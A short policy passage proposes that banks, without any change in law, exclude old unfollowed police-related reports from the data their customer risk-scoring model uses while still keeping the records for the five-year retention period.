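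Without any change in the law, banks could stop using old reports that the police never followed up. If the police haven't asked about a customer within a few years of a report, the bank should remove it from the data its model uses to score the customer and the people they deal with. Banks generally have to keep the records for at least five years, but they don't have to use them in the model.
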